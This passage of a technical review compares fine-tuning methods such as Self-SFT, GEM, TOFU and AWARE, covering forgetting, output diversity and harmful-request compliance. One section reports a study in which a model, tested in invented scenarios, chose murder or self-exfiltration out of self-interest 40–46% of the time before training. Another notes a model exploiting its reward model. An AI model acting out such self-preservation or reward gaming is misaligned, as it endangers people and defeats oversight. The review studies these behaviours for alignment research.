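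Chen and colleagues also tried sampling less often. In Self-SFT, the starting model answered each prompt five times and was then trained on its correct answers for two epochs. This still caused severe forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO. Two Qwen models that instead produced new answers at the start of every epoch reached about the same accuracy as with SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting.

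Self-SFT failed even though it has the same filtered target that worked best in the toy task. A small network can learn the right proportions among ten labels, but a language model on its second epoch sees the same few long answers again and may start to memorise them. Self-SFT and the version with new answers train on the same kind of data during the first epoch, so most of the difference between them presumably arises later, when only Self-SFT repeats answers. Running Self-SFT for a single epoch on more prompts would test this.

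The two teams disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 on their two smaller models, or 27% of the variance. This single correlation is hard to interpret because they pooled tasks with very different scales. The smaller Qwen model's divergences ranged from 0.4 to 9 nats on MMLU and from 35 to about 900 on Countdown. In four of the six comparisons between their two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. GRPO had the smallest divergence and forgot least in all six cases.

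### Weights or fresh samples

SFT on the larger model's responses, Self-SFT and REINFORCE all gave correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0. Forgetting still ranged from severe to almost none depending on which model generated the answers and when, so the weights cannot explain the difference.

But the weights are still necessary. If a model trains on its own fresh samples with equal weights, the expected gradient is

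$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average the model learns nothing. The weights determine what it learns, and sampling from the current model limits how much else changes.

Fresh responses alone accounted for nearly half of DAR's lead over ordinary DPO. To show that reward weighting itself reduces forgetting, researchers would need to compare the same weights on fixed and fresh responses, and different weights on the same fresh responses. Fresh responses also don't fix two of the other faults. Qwen2.5-Math gave less varied answers after training on its own correct ones, and a model trained with DAR exploited its reward model once He and colleagues removed the constraint keeping it close to the original model.

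### Changing the training responses

Reward weighting can only select among the responses in a dataset, but developers can also rewrite responses to help a behaviour carry over to new prompts. In the boxing experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, adding a sentence that stated the rule made the behaviour carry over to nearly all non-mathematical questions. A neutral sentence had a smaller effect, and other neutral sentences had even smaller ones, raising the rate of boxing on these questions to between about 21% and 45%. The content of the sentence therefore matters, but it does not explain the whole effect.

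De la Fuente and Conmy also masked the loss on the boxed answers, which is equivalent to giving those tokens zero weight. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers to non-mathematical questions, because it had learned to write the rule and then followed it. A developer who gave zero weight to every token that displays an unwanted behaviour could fail in the same way if the surrounding text still implied that behaviour. Reward weighting would probably not have produced the improvement either, because a reward for correct maths gives a solution the same score with or without the extra sentence.

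Their second experiment was about keeping old abilities. They trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself. To some runs they added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated, generic prompts. They tested ability with the GPQA science questions and the intended behaviour with invented scenarios that tempt the model into murder or exfiltration out of self-interest. The misbehaviour column averages the murder and exfiltration rates.

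| Training | Science accuracy (%) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's responses | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Claude's responses, with Qwen's own answers mixed in | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude's responses, then Qwen's own answers | 71.2 | 41.0 |
| Claude's responses without the 5% most surprising tokens | 63.3 | 4.3 |
| The same, with Qwen's own answers mixed in | 65.7 | 14.0 |

Mixing the model's own answers into the training data preserved both its ability and the new behaviour. Training on them afterwards restored the ability but nearly eliminated the behaviour, though this result comes from a separate earlier run. The team did not take all the measurements in the same session, so small differences mean little. Part of the loss in ability came from the model failing to reach a final answer. In a related run that updated all the parameters, the model trained only on Claude's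 responses gave a final answer to about 71% of the science questions, compared with 98% before training. Extra data alone did not help, since using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same generic prompts left accuracy at 38.9% in a single run.

The last two rows are close to a test of combining weights with this method. Dropping the tokens that the starting model found least probable is a crude version of the probability weights in DFT. Dropping them recovered much of the lost accuracy without any added data. Doing this with the model's own answers produced no further gain in accuracy, and the intended behaviour was weaker.

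De la Fuente and Conmy did not test reward weights in this setting. The obvious choice, a reward for the philosophy of impermanence, would give low scores to Qwen's answers about unrelated topics. Those answers are included to protect its abilities, and low weights would remove most of their effect, so they would need a separate fixed weight.

### Losses that preserve entropy

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the model's outputs varied by changing the SFT loss function. They were concerned that ordinary SFT makes good alternatives less likely as well as bad ones. For example, training on "I like coffee" also makes the model less likely to produce "I like tea".

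The simplest version of their method, GEM, lowers only the most probable token and stops once the token in the data has become the most probable. The general version lowers tokens in proportion to a sharpened distribution,

$$q_j\propto p_j^{1/\kappa},\qquad 0<\kappa<1,$$

so the pull on the token in the data is $1-q$ instead of $1-p$. With two possible tokens and $\kappa=0.7$, a token that already has a probability of 99% gets a pull of 0.0014 instead of 0.01. The pressure fades sooner but never reaches zero. A model that trained for long enough on one response per prompt would still memorise it.

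Li and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they sampled repeatedly from Llama 3.1 8B, GEM beat SFT by 5 points in chat and 8 points in code generation, and it often needed half as many samples to match the other methods. They also report 83% less "alignment tax", their term for the loss of earlier abilities.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM's gradient equals that of SFT on the sharpened distribution $q$. At convergence, a GEM model should therefore match an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature. If 75% of the data continue with one token and 25% with another, GEM at $\kappa=0.7$ converges to probabilities of 68% and 32%. Real training runs stop before convergence, so the two methods can still produce different models.

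GEM would therefore partly undo reward weights. With several responses per prompt, the weighted version leads to $p\propto(d\cdot w)^{\kappa}$, where $d$ is the data distribution. For exponential weights, this replaces the temperature $\beta$ with $\beta/\kappa$ and also flattens the data distribution. A developer using both would have to lower $\beta$ to keep the same preference for good responses.

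Klypa and Cherednichenko's loss, TOFU, adds a weight to GEM that emphasizes tokens the model gives low probability. In one setting, the weight is 1.07 at a probability of 1%, 0.60 at 50% and 0.0003 at 99%. DFT does nearly the reverse. They say SFT makes models neglect rare patterns in the data and forget variety from pretraining, and that TOFU counters both without lowering quality. But the weight doesn't depend on whether an unlikely token is a good alternative or a mistake. An outside score might help distinguish the two.

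They also report that SFT narrowed the range of outputs across many models. Skobelev and colleagues found that SFT can bring a model's variety close to that of people. Both findings can hold, because a model can start out more varied than people.

### Adding SFT to preference training, and a reward to SFT

One method that is easy to confuse with reward-weighted SFT adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses to a preference loss such as DPO's, and weights every chosen response equally. The title of *Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer* (2024) refers to this use of SFT.

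In the earlier example with two contradictory judgements, DPO's loss was the same whether the judged responses had probabilities of 50% each or 1% each. Adding the SFT loss with a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.07 in the first case and 0.46 in the second, so training favours keeping probability on the judged responses. The SFT term limits a weakness of DPO here, but nothing limits the SFT term. Developers could multiply that term by reward weights, but it is useful here without them, so this example isn't evidence about whether weights reduce overfitting in SFT.

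The other arrangement starts with SFT and adds a reward term. In AWARE, which Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) present in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, the model generates four answers to each training prompt, and another language model scores them for safety or accuracy. The update is

$$(1-b)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,b\cdot\frac14\sum_{i=1}^4 A_i\,\nabla\log p(\hat y_i\mid x),$$

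where $y$ is the training response, $\hat y_i$ are the model's own answers, $A_i$ are their advantages and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward term. The gate $b$ is meant to be large when the model's own answers score badly or inconsistently. If they all score very badly, the model trains on a refusal instead.

The factor $1-b$ scales the SFT loss based on the scores of the model's own answers. Unlike a reward weight, it ignores the quality of the training response. Suppose a harmful request is paired with a harmful training response, and the model's own four answers are all safe refusals. The gate $b$ is then meant to be near zero, so the model trains on the harmful response at almost full weight. A reward weight would be low for that response.

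The printed formula for the gate, $b=(1-\gamma e^{-\sigma})(1-\mu^{\rho})$, also cannot work with the stated settings. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, and with $\gamma=3$ the first factor is always negative. The experiments presumably used a different version of the formula.

Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions mixed with harmful examples, then measured how often it answered a separate set of harmful requests. DPO-C is an alternative method that keeps the model close to an aligned reference model, especially in the first few tokens.

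| Harmful share of the training data | SFT | DPO-C | AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.5% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 52.3% | 34.3% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 68.3% | 34.9% |

The first row indicates the limit of what weighting the training responses could achieve here. A perfect filter would leave only harmless data, but after SFT on such data the model still answered 71.5% of harmful requests. AWARE did much better even when 40% of the data were harmful. This improvement must come from either the reward on the model's own answers or the refusals that AWARE adds to the data, rather than from selecting good training responses.
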